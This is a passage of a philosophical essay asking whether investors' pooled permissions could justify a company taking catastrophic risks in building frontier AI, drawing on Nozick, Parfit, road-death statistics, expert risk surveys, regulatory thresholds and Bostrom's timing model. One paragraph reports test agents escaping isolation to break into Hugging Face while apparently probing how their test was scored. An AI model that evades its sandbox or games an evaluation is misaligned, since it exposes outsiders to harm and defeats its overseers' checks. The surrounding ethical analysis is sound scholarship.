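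Greenhouse gas emissions are another example. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considered whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He examined a series of moral principles and found none that made it wrong, mainly because, he argued, one person's drive will not make global warming any worse. He also thought governments have a duty to address global warming. He rightly saw no contradiction between these views, because even if each driver may take his drive, it doesn't follow that they may all go on warming the planet together.

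Other philosophers think Sinnott-Armstrong was too lenient toward the driver. In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, John Nolt (2011) roughly estimated that the average American's emissions cause serious suffering or death to one or two future people. If that is even close, people have much less permission to emit than they suppose, so there is less individual permission to add up to a joint one.

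Nozick discusses tiny harms in *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose a polluter does twenty cents' worth of damage to every person in the United States. With 340 million people, the damage comes to $68 million, but nobody will sue over twenty cents. Nozick suggests that law firms could sue on behalf of the whole public, pay each person who claimed a share, and keep some of the unclaimed money.

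This really is a case of pooling, and it seems unobjectionable. A lawyer can combine 340 million small claims and demand $68 million because each person was already entitled to twenty cents and could have sued for it alone, even if doing so made little sense. But the lawyer is pooling the claims of the people the polluter harmed. It would be odd for the polluter to reply that his shareholders had pooled their individual permissions to cause twenty cents' worth of damage.

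### Nozick on what an association may do

In the next chapter Nozick makes a general claim about groups that seems to help the pooling argument. He imagines people without a government who form protective associations to defend themselves and punish wrongdoers. He holds that an association's legitimate powers are merely the *sum* of the rights its members transfer to it, and that every right it has is "decomposable without residue" into rights its members could have exercised alone.

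Nozick holds, with an exception, that a group can't be justified in doing something that its individual members aren't justified in doing. Essential Scholars (2022) leave out the exception in their summary of his view. A group may have a right to do C, which no member has a right to do alone, if C is identical to D and E, and some members have the right to do D and others the right to do E. For example, one man may have a right to cross the field east of a river, and another the field west of it. Neither may carry a parcel across both fields, but together they may get it across by meeting at the bridge.

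The defender can say that investors do just this, because each has the right to impose a small risk, and the company's large risk is the same as all the small ones together.

To use Nozick's exception, though, the defender has to find the small acts. The bus company from the pooling argument meets this condition because its operations consist of trips, and a single bus owner could make any one of them. The company may run several hundred buses if each trip would be permissible by itself and the city has room for them all. The number of savers who own the company doesn't matter, because the acts being added up are trips. If one rich woman bought out all ten thousand savers, the same buses could go on running.

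Building a frontier AI system can't be divided this way. Suppose ten million investors pay for a hundred-day training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Each investor's share is less than a second of the run. If one investor rented the computers for that long, he would get nothing useful and endanger nobody. If all ten million did this separately, each starting from scratch, they would still have no model. The danger arises only when one organization does the whole job, so a ten-millionth of the job doesn't carry a small, independent risk. In Nozick's terms, dividing the company's act among its investors leaves a residue, which includes all the risk of death.

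Perhaps the defender can instead say that the company's act was just its investors' share purchases combined with its engineers' work. Each investor surely had the right to buy shares, and the company couldn't have built anything without their money.

This reading would permit too much. Suppose a car with someone asleep inside is parked at the edge of a cliff. One man can lean against it all afternoon without moving it, and we can assume he is permitted to. Ten men leaning together would push it over. Their joint act is identical to ten acts of leaning, each of which would have been permissible alone, but they may not lean on the car together. Nozick's exception therefore needs something like Huemer's "whether or not", so that each person must have the right to do his part even when the others are doing theirs. The men by the car don't have that right, and it would beg the question to assume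 that the investors do.

The investors can't supply the missing permission by voting either. Nozick considers a right of the form "you may do this if 51 percent of the others agree". If people had rights like that, a group could do things that none of its members could do separately, but he denies that anyone has them. Shareholders can vote on which permissible things the company will do, but on his view their votes can't make anything else permissible. Some philosophers believe that groups have powers of their own, but anyone who relies on such powers has given up the claim that the company's permission is the sum of the investors' permissions.

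Just before he discusses associations, Nozick also adds up risks, but he treats the total as a reason to stop people, which is the opposite of what pooling needs. He is worried about people who don't join any association and punish offenders themselves, by methods that sometimes punish the wrong person. If many people did this, the combined risk would endanger everyone, and others would be entitled to prohibit their activities taken together.

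Nozick then has trouble saying whom to stop, as he does with other acts that are dangerous only in total. The people who punish on their own could agree to cut back, perhaps by drawing lots for a limited number of rights to continue. But each would do better to stay out and carry on while the others cut back, and Nozick can't see what would entitle anyone to single out a person who did so. Rabinowitz blames this difficulty on Nozick's assumption that any rule about risky acts must be one that a person acting alone could enforce.

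### A small share of a large risk

The defender's best reply is to divide the risk among the investors anyway. Suppose the system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and the company has ten million investors. Each investor's share is then a one-in-a-billion chance, which is about the chance that making toast starts a fatal fire, and nobody needs permission to make toast. The defender argues that if every investor is within his rights, no one has done anything wrong.

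A large risk doesn't become many small ones when many people share responsibility for it. Suppose 100,000 people each pay a dollar to hire a man to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger with a six-chambered revolver. Each contributor's share of the risk is one in 600,000, but the stranger still has a one-in-six chance of being killed. If another 900,000 people contribute, each share becomes ten times smaller, but the stranger's risk stays the same.

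A careful driver imposes a small risk of her own. If she stays at home, the people along her road are slightly safer, and if half the drivers stay at home, they are much safer. Her risk also doesn't depend on the other drivers, since she could hit someone on a road with no other cars. An investor who sells his shares to somebody else makes no one safer, and if all the other investors pulled out, his money would create no danger because there would be no system. He has a share of the responsibility, perhaps a small one, for one large risk, rather than imposing a small risk by himself.

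Shares are useful for dividing the damages a company owes, and perhaps some of the blame, but Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that they are a poor guide to what someone should do. In his example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can raise the lift by standing together on a platform. One of the four could leave and save ten other people by himself, and a fifth person is ready to take his place. If he decides by his share of the lives saved, he will stay, because a quarter of a hundred is 25 and he could save only ten elsewhere. But if he leaves, both the miners and the ten others will survive.

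The defender can improve the reply by asking what difference each investor makes, instead of assigning each a share of the total risk. More money may let the company build a larger system sooner, so perhaps each purchase raises the total risk by something like one in a billion. This proposal is more serious because it describes an actual effect of the purchase. It may even show that someone with a pension fund does nothing wrong by leaving his money where it is.

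But that conclusion is about the person with the pension. His effect on the total is like that of Sinnott-Armstrong's Sunday drive, which may be permissible even though the warming that all the drives cause together is not. The company is exposing everyone to a 1 percent chance of death, rather than raising their risk by one in a billion, and it would need permission to impose the 1 percent risk.

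## How large the sum would be, and how one catastrophe differs from many accidents

Suppose those objections fail, and the investors' permissions do combine into one large permission for the company. Premise 4 is that this permission is large enough to cover the risk of developing frontier AI. Someone who defends adding permissions together can hardly object to calculating whether the total is large enough.

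A bad moment on the road usually kills one or two people, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill billions. To compare them we can use expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Let *r* be the expected deaths of other people that one person may cause in a year, *N* the number of investors, *p* the chance that the company causes a catastrophe in a given year, and *D* the number of people it would kill. The investors' allowance is *N* × *r* and the company's risk is *p* × *D*, so the company stays within the allowance only if

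*p* ≤ *N* × *r* / *D*

### What the road figures allow

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which keeps the official count of deaths on American roads, reported 39,254 deaths for 2024. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts the total at 36,640 for 2025 and at 7,770 for the first quarter of 2026, down 4.3 percent from a year earlier.

Some of these people died because of their own driving, as when a man falls asleep at the wheel and hits a tree. If we assume, in round numbers, that 20,000 of the people who die each year are victims of someone else's driving, and that the country has 240 million drivers, then *r* is 20,000 divided by 240 million, or about 0.00008. That is about one other person killed each year for every 12,000 drivers.

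A hundred million investors, a generous number for one company, would have a combined allowance of about 8,300 expected deaths a year. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the company may take about a one-in-a-million chance of causing it each year.

That is far more than the one in 100 trillion that a single investor could claim, but it is still very little. To take a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within a year, the company would need nearly a trillion investors, about 120 times the world's population.

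Finding more investors raises the limit only until everyone has invested. At that point *N* would equal *D*, so the limit would be *r*, or about one in 12,000. (The company might then not need the pooling argument, since it could claim that everyone had agreed.) A rough check gives a similar answer. The World Health Organization estimates that the world's roads kill about 1.19 million people a year, or about one in 7,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. That figure includes the victims of drunk drivers and drivers who killed only themselves.

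Changing the assumptions changes the limit:

| Investors | Expected deaths of others that each may cause in a year | Deaths in the catastrophe | Highest chance allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 12,000 | 8.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 12,000 | 8.2 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,800 (60,000 miles of driving) | 8.2 billion | 1 in 230,000 |
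| 8.2 billion | 1 in 12,000 | 8.2 billion | 1 in 12,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 12,000 | 1 million | 1 in 120 |

In the 60,000-mile row, every investor drives as much as a busy chauffeur. The row uses the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles from AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA: Traffic Deaths Declined Significantly in 2025*, and again counts only a little over half of the deaths. A defender may prefer this row because a careful person is permitted to drive that much. But the national average includes drunk drivers, and nobody is permitted to drive drunk, so a careful driver's *r* must be lower than the average.

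Basing the allowance on actual road deaths also has an odd consequence. In 1972 American roads killed about 54,600 people, although the country had half as many drivers as it has now. Investors in 1972 would therefore have had three times as much permission to endanger humanity as investors have today, and that permission would have shrunk as cars got better brakes and seat belts. The defender could avoid this by setting *r* at the level of danger that people ought to accept from a driver, but he would then need another way to find the number.

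All these limits are too high, because investors who drive have already used their permissions. If a tenth of the 100 million investors don't drive, and only they have permissions left to give, the limit falls to about one in ten million. The nurse whose pension fund holds shares in four AI developers would also have to divide her permission among them.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the size of the risk that the allowance has to cover. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

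The experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds, ranging from toxic content to AI that acts against human goals. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy.

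If companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts on average estimated a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. They estimated a 21 percent chance from people using AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and at least a 10 percent chance for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, the two highest estimates fell to 12 percent, but none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

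A catastrophe of this kind may kill far fewer than 8.2 billion people, in which case the formula allows a higher chance of it. With a million deaths and 100 million investors, the limit is one in 120 a year, or about 4 percent over five years, which is well below 12 percent. With half a billion investors, the five-year limit rises to about 21 percent, roughly what the experts estimated without further precautions. So the pooled permissions might be large enough if a catastrophe killed only a million people.

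But a million deaths was the minimum for a catastrophe, and the category included the end of humanity. If the catastrophes the experts had in mind would kill 100 million people on average, covering a 21 percent chance of one would take about 50 billion investors. Some experts may also have been thinking of a financial loss that killed nobody. Permission to endanger people on the road doesn't obviously include permission to cause a $100 billion loss, and the road figures can't be used to convert one into the other.

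The percentages are also less exact than they look. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that specialists in a danger often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. Some of the experts volunteered through a public form, and volunteers may worry about AI risk more than their colleagues do. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Adding up the 24 percentages would not give an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

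The format may also have raised the answers. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in every box. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with precautions, where a catastrophe meant a million deaths or comparable harm. One of those risks was AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. That is unjust, but it is hard to see how it would have a 5 percent chance of doing so much harm.

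An older survey asked more directly about extinction. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. They asked others how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way the outcome could happen. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

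Forecasters have given lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median expert on AI gave AI about a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record predicting world events, gave it 0.38 percent. According to Saeri and colleagues, estimates from forecasting tournaments for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, although Karger's tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The superforecasters were good at questions about elections and oil prices, whose answers are known within a year or two. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts for the end of the century, and all the 2022 forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released.

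100 million investors would have an allowance of about 0.008 percent for the years 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' estimate is nearly fifty times as large, and the AI experts' is almost four hundred times as large. If all of humanity invested, the allowance for the same period would be about 0.65 percent, which is more than the superforecasters' estimate but less than the experts'. These estimates are for AI as a whole, and a single company might be responsible for only a tenth of the risk. But a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate would still exceed the allowance of 100 million investors.

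Someone who thinks the experts are badly wrong could still accept premise 4. If the yearly chance of extinction is one in 20 million, the pooled permissions of 5 million non-driving investors would be enough to cover it, though no single investor's would be. But the investors would be relying on a probability thousands of times lower than most published estimates.

### Many accidents and one cause

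Two risks with the same expected deaths may not be equally acceptable. Suppose 100 million people drive for a year, and each has an independent one-in-12,000 chance of killing a stranger. Between 8,000 and 8,700 people will almost certainly die. Now suppose the drivers stay at home and the company takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are about the same, but there is a 99.9999 percent chance that nobody dies.

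Defenders of pooling should make more of the fact that, in nearly every case, the company's gamble spares about 8,300 people whom the drivers would have killed. If we cared only about what will probably happen, we should much prefer the gamble.

Expected deaths are a sensible guide to road policy because a government faces the same small risk millions of times, so the yearly total comes out close to the average. The government can also learn from fatal accidents, as when engineers rebuild a junction where several people have died. American road deaths have fallen every year since 2021. Nobody could recover from an extinction, learn from it, or make up for it by being more careful the following year.

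The number of deaths is a separate matter from whether they share a cause. If each person in a village of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, and the accidents are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and almost no chance that more than six people do. If the only danger is instead a dam above the village, with a one-in-1,000 chance of bursting and drowning everyone, each villager is exactly as likely to die as before. The dam is a *correlated risk*, one in which a single cause harms many people together.

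Each villager has more to lose from the dam than from ordinary accidents, even though his chance of death is the same in both villages. If a man dies by falling off his roof, his wife and neighbors can bring up his children, and somebody will look after his orchard. If the dam bursts, it kills the children, the neighbors and anyone who might have taken over the orchard. Because he cares about what happens to these people after he dies, he can object to the dam on his own behalf, without adding anybody else's complaint to his. This gives an ex ante contractualist a way to distinguish the two villages, which the equal chances of death seem to rule out.

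Survivors of a disaster are worse off when it has also struck everyone around them. In February 1972 a dam made of coal waste gave way above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The flood killed 125 people and left most of the valley's 5,000 residents homeless. The sociologist Kai Erikson, who interviewed survivors for *Everything in Its Path* (1976), concluded that losing their community, as well as their relatives and houses, made it much harder for them to recover. About 125 people now die on American roads every thirty hours, but their families usually still have their communities.

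A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilization could recover from the first war and might then last for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree. If he was right, counting 8.2 billion deaths leaves out most of what would be lost, and the limit on *p* should be far below one in a million. A reader who doubts that people who will never exist can lose anything may reject Parfit's view and still accept the villager's complaint about the dam.

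The decision analyst Ralph Keeney gave an argument on the other side in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a mine will certainly kill one of two workers. The manager can choose which one, or he can change the work so that each has an independent 50 percent chance of dying. Most people would call the second arrangement fairer. It has a one-in-four chance of killing both workers and the same chance of killing neither. So someone who prefers it, and who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must be willing to risk two deaths for an equal chance of none, which is the opposite of an aversion to large accidents.

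Keeney's result is correct, but it depends on judging outcomes only by the number of deaths. A person who wants the workers to have equal chances can value fairness separately. In this case the manager could also have them draw straws, which would give each the same 50 percent chance and ensure that one survived.

### Aaron James on systemic risk

Correlated risk often comes from many people doing things that are harmless separately. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) defines *systemic risks* as those that people produce through connected actions, none of which is wrong or more than a negligible cause of the danger. For example, a thousand banks that each make a few more mortgage loans may cause a crash, even though no single bank's extra loans threaten the economy. The effects can be serious and are hard to predict by assessing one action at a time.

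Aaron James, who defended ex ante contractualism against Fried, argues in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017) that people can impose such a risk unjustly even if the harm never happens, and even if nobody in particular is to blame. He bases this on a duty of "collective due care", which requires people who benefit from a system of connected activities to take together the precautions reasonably available to them, so that each person in danger can expect to gain more than he loses. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that Holmes made his remark about railroads and factories before anyone had caused environmental harm on a global scale.

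The pooling argument and James's argument both start from the observation that each person's contribution is innocent by itself. The defender of pooling infers that the contributors have a joint permission, whereas James infers that they have a joint duty to take care. James's inference is more natural, at least for the banks. If the economy is in danger even though no bank does anything wrong by itself, someone has to address the total risk, and it would be strange for the bankers to conclude otherwise.

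James's theory fits the competition among AI companies better than it fits a single company, because he was mainly concerned with dangers that nobody directs. A company has managers who choose what to build and can be blamed if they choose recklessly. The experts in the Delphi study gave nearly a 17 percent chance of catastrophe to "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. Each developer, like each bank, may reasonably think that stopping alone would make little difference. On James's view, the developers would still have a duty to take precautions together.

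### Limits on accidents with many deaths

Regulators also set *risk thresholds*, which limit how much risk companies may impose. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples from several industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

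The pooled allowance looks modest by the nuclear standard. A company with 100 million investors would expose each person to a yearly risk of about one in a million, right at the "broadly acceptable" level. Even if all of humanity invested, the risk would be one in 12,000, just inside the limit. But the standard limits only the risk to each individual, so the same limit would apply to a plant that might kill one neighbor and a company that might kill everyone.

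Some regulators therefore add limits on accidents that kill many people at once. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on what people had been prepared to tolerate from the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

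Under the Dutch criterion for group risk near hazardous plants, the permitted chance of an accident falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths increases tenfold. The criterion allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Dutch officials treat it as a guide and may depart from it if they give reasons.

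Under the pooling formula, the permitted chance of an accident falls only in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so the formula gives no extra weight to large accidents. Analysts often extend the British figure in the same way, from one in 5,000 for 50 deaths to one in 50,000 for 500. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, it would permit a chance of one in 820 billion a year. The Dutch rule would permit less than one in 10²². Nobody designed either rule for extinction, and no activity could be shown to be that safe, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But the British limit for a chemical plant is the same however many people own it.

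Many economists and safety engineers think it is a mistake to give extra weight to avoiding large accidents. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander, in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), argued that limits like the Dutch one can lead to unreasonable decisions. ("FN" refers to a graph of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.) Suppose that one plant has a yearly chance of one in 5 million of killing 100 people, and another has a yearly chance of one in 125,000 of killing ten. The first plant fails the Dutch criterion and the second passes. But the second can be expected to kill four times as many people, so a government that closed the first and kept the second would be choosing the option with more expected deaths.

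Ordinary people make the same mistake when they avoid a dramatic danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, several times the number of people on the four hijacked planes.

This objection is good for chemical plants. A hundred deaths in one explosion are terrible, but the country survives them, and it is hard to justify saving those hundred people if several hundred others would then die one at a time. The objection is much weaker for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, since there would then be no country to go on saving lives. The objection also doesn't help the defender of pooling very much. If he persuades us to count every death equally, however it occurs, we return to the original formula, which allowed his 100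 million investors a chance of one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to state limits of this kind, which few if any seemed to have done when they wrote. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it is taking is acceptable. But they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without settling them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much.

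An aircraft manufacturer can support its risk estimate of one in a billion by testing parts until they break and studying the records of millions of flights. An AI developer has no comparable record, because no AI system has ever caused an extinction. The developer can't yet tell whether the risk is one in a million or one in a thousand, and its investors would need a thousand times as many permissions in the second case.

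## Whether the risk from frontier AI is reciprocal

Even if a developer could show that its risk was small enough for the investors' permissions to cover, the argument would still need premise 5, that the risk is of a kind those permissions cover. Drivers are permitted to endanger each other partly because they all impose roughly the same risk on one another. But someone who has never built an AI system imposes no comparable risk on the people who build them.

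A defender of pooling can reply that an AI catastrophe would kill the developers too, and that rival developers endanger each other. They can also reply that everybody exposes everybody else to risk from some kind of technology, and that the people at risk may have far more to gain than to lose.

### Sharing a danger and exchanging dangers

An AI system that killed everyone would kill the company's engineers, directors and shareholders too, so they seem to accept the same risk they impose on other people.

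Suppose a pilot enjoys flying an old plane low over a town. If the engine fails, he will probably die along with whoever is in the house he hits. He shares the townspeople's danger, but they impose none on him, because nothing they do could bring down his plane. Fletcher's test compares the risks that two parties impose on each other, so it leaves out the pilot's risk to himself. The people in the houses would be in exactly the same danger if he flew the plane by remote control from a field outside town.

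The townspeople may still find it reassuring that he is on board, since he has a strong reason to check the engine. But they should be less reassured if he has a lot to gain from the flight. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off danger of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even larger risks. A founder who expects a successful system to keep him alive for centuries may rationally accept a large chance of dying next year.

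### Rival developers

If two companies are each building a system that might kill everyone, each endangers the other's staff to about the same degree. Perhaps developers, like drivers, form one of Fletcher's communities of risk. If so, a developer that takes the usual precautions owes nothing to a rival it happens to harm.

But other people don't belong to that community. Suppose two tenants in an apartment building both make fireworks in their kitchens. Neither is in a good position to complain about the other, but the family upstairs can complain about both. The second tenant imposes a risk on the first in return, but he also makes the family less safe.

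Developers also cite their rivals as a reason to continue. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes a race in which each company cuts corners because it can't trust the others not to exploit its caution, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he dragged his feet on AI until he realized it was happening with or without him, then decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. That may be an honest account of his reasons, but people who don't develop AI are also exposed to the risk.

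Even if the race excuses the developers, as the gunman excused the cab driver who jumped from his moving cab, an excuse wouldn't give them the permission that premise 5 requires. To excuse a killing under duress, Fletcher wrote, "is not to acknowledge a right to kill". The excuse is also not very good. Fletcher noted that compulsion seldom comes up in cases about blasting or crop dusting, because people usually choose those activities knowing the risks. People who found AI companies usually do so knowing the risks too.

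Outsiders already bear some of the risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face belongs to the AI industry, so it isn't a perfect example of an outsider, but it wasn't exposing OpenAI to a similar danger in return.

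### Technological risk in general

Almost everyone in a modern society endangers other people with technology. A gas boiler can blow up the house next door, and someone who takes antibiotics carelessly can help breed bacteria that kill a stranger. A defender of pooling might say AI is one more contribution to a danger everybody creates.

Fletcher had trouble saying when two risks are of the same kind, and "technological risk" is a very broad category. Using it would make the risk from the reservoir in *Rylands* reciprocal, since the miners used pumps and explosives. Even if AI and gas boilers do create the same kind of risk, reciprocal risks must also be roughly equal in degree. A company that took even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone could expect to kill as many people as 100 million drivers do in a year.

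The large number of people who use AI does not make its risk reciprocal, because using a technology is different from creating the danger, just as switching on a lamp is different from building a dam to power it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that only a small number of companies develop and release frontier systems. The risk might become reciprocal if every household trained its own system, as it would have in *Rylands* if everyone had kept a reservoir. That would satisfy Fletcher's test, but it would also put everyone in much more danger.

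### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

People who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, which helps make the risk from traffic fair to them. If the people AI endangers would benefit enough from it, perhaps they would have no complaint either, even though they impose no similar risk in return.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a version of this case for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone else alive will die within decades. He thinks superintelligence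 might cure diseases and reverse aging.

His simplest model compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He supposes that the average person now has 40 years left. If success gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people a longer life expectancy if

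(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Bostrom gives the figures for 60 years, and the 44 percent follows from his formula for people who care less about more distant years.

| Life expectancy after success | Further assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
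| 1,400 years | People discount future years at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 60 years | Life after success is twice as good | 67% |

Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would take about a 33 percent chance of killing everyone to cancel the expected gain. Someone who thinks 1,400 years is fantasy therefore can't dismiss the argument on that ground alone.

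Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a success, *p*₀ the risk of launching today, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years from now, or immediately if the answer is negative. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is about two and a half years, by which time it has fallen to about 3 percent.

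He adds that safety research may go fastest once a system is ready, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. He suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as development moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

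The very short waits come partly from Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people alive are not yet old. With that death rate, his formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven is a little too high, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. Most people can therefore wait much longer for safety research than the model suggests.

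In one copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that individuals would have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the copy posted for online discussion, he uses the better word "plausible" instead.

### Unequal gains, future people and consent

A heart patient who risks her life in surgery gets the extra years herself if it succeeds. Suppose only one person in ten could get the rejuvenation treatment. Average life expectancy after a success would still be 176 years, and Bostrom's formula would allow a risk of up to 77 percent. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. If they knew in advance that they wouldn't get the treatment, perhaps because no clinic in their country offered it, each would have a strong complaint, as the ten people beside the bridge did.

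Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and those who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he leaves this outside the paper's scope. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. If the worst off have priority, he adds, the best date is earlier still. This is a good reply to the view that only rich technologists could want to move fast, but it assumes that the poor would receive the benefits.

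Some outcomes may also be worse than extinction. In the online discussion, a commenter called cousin_it objected that the model leaves out a future in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep many others in servitude they can't escape.

Even if everyone gained the same number of years, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose success would add 20 years to every life. By Bostrom's reasoning, a woman with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80 percent, but a boy with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent. At a 50 percent risk, she should want the launch and he should not. In a hospital, each could decide separately, but launching superintelligence would affect them both.

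Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that working out what follows from various theoretical positions can be valuable. He told another critic that he wouldn't argue that this standpoint is the correct one, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the 97 percent figure isn't a conclusion about how much risk people should accept overall. Many people alive today also care a good deal about whether humanity has a future.

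The surgery comparison is weakest on who decides. Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that one can analyze the tradeoffs to inform her choice without settling who should make it. This is fair, but a company needs more than an analysis to justify acting, just as a surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a woman's life still may not perform it without her consent.

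In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he considers going a little too far, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree first.

If Bostrom's argument survives all of these objections, a developer may launch its system because the people it endangers can expect to gain from it. The developer then doesn't need its investors' permissions.

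The argument still wouldn't justify a company launching whenever it liked. If waiting a year would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, waiting is better even in Bostrom's model, with its high death rate. And if a rival would have built the system anyway, a company can't take credit for all 1,360 extra years, only for making superintelligence arrive sooner, perhaps by a few months. So developers have a much weaker claim to be saving everyone's life when they say that someone else will build it if they don't.

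### Paying for the risk

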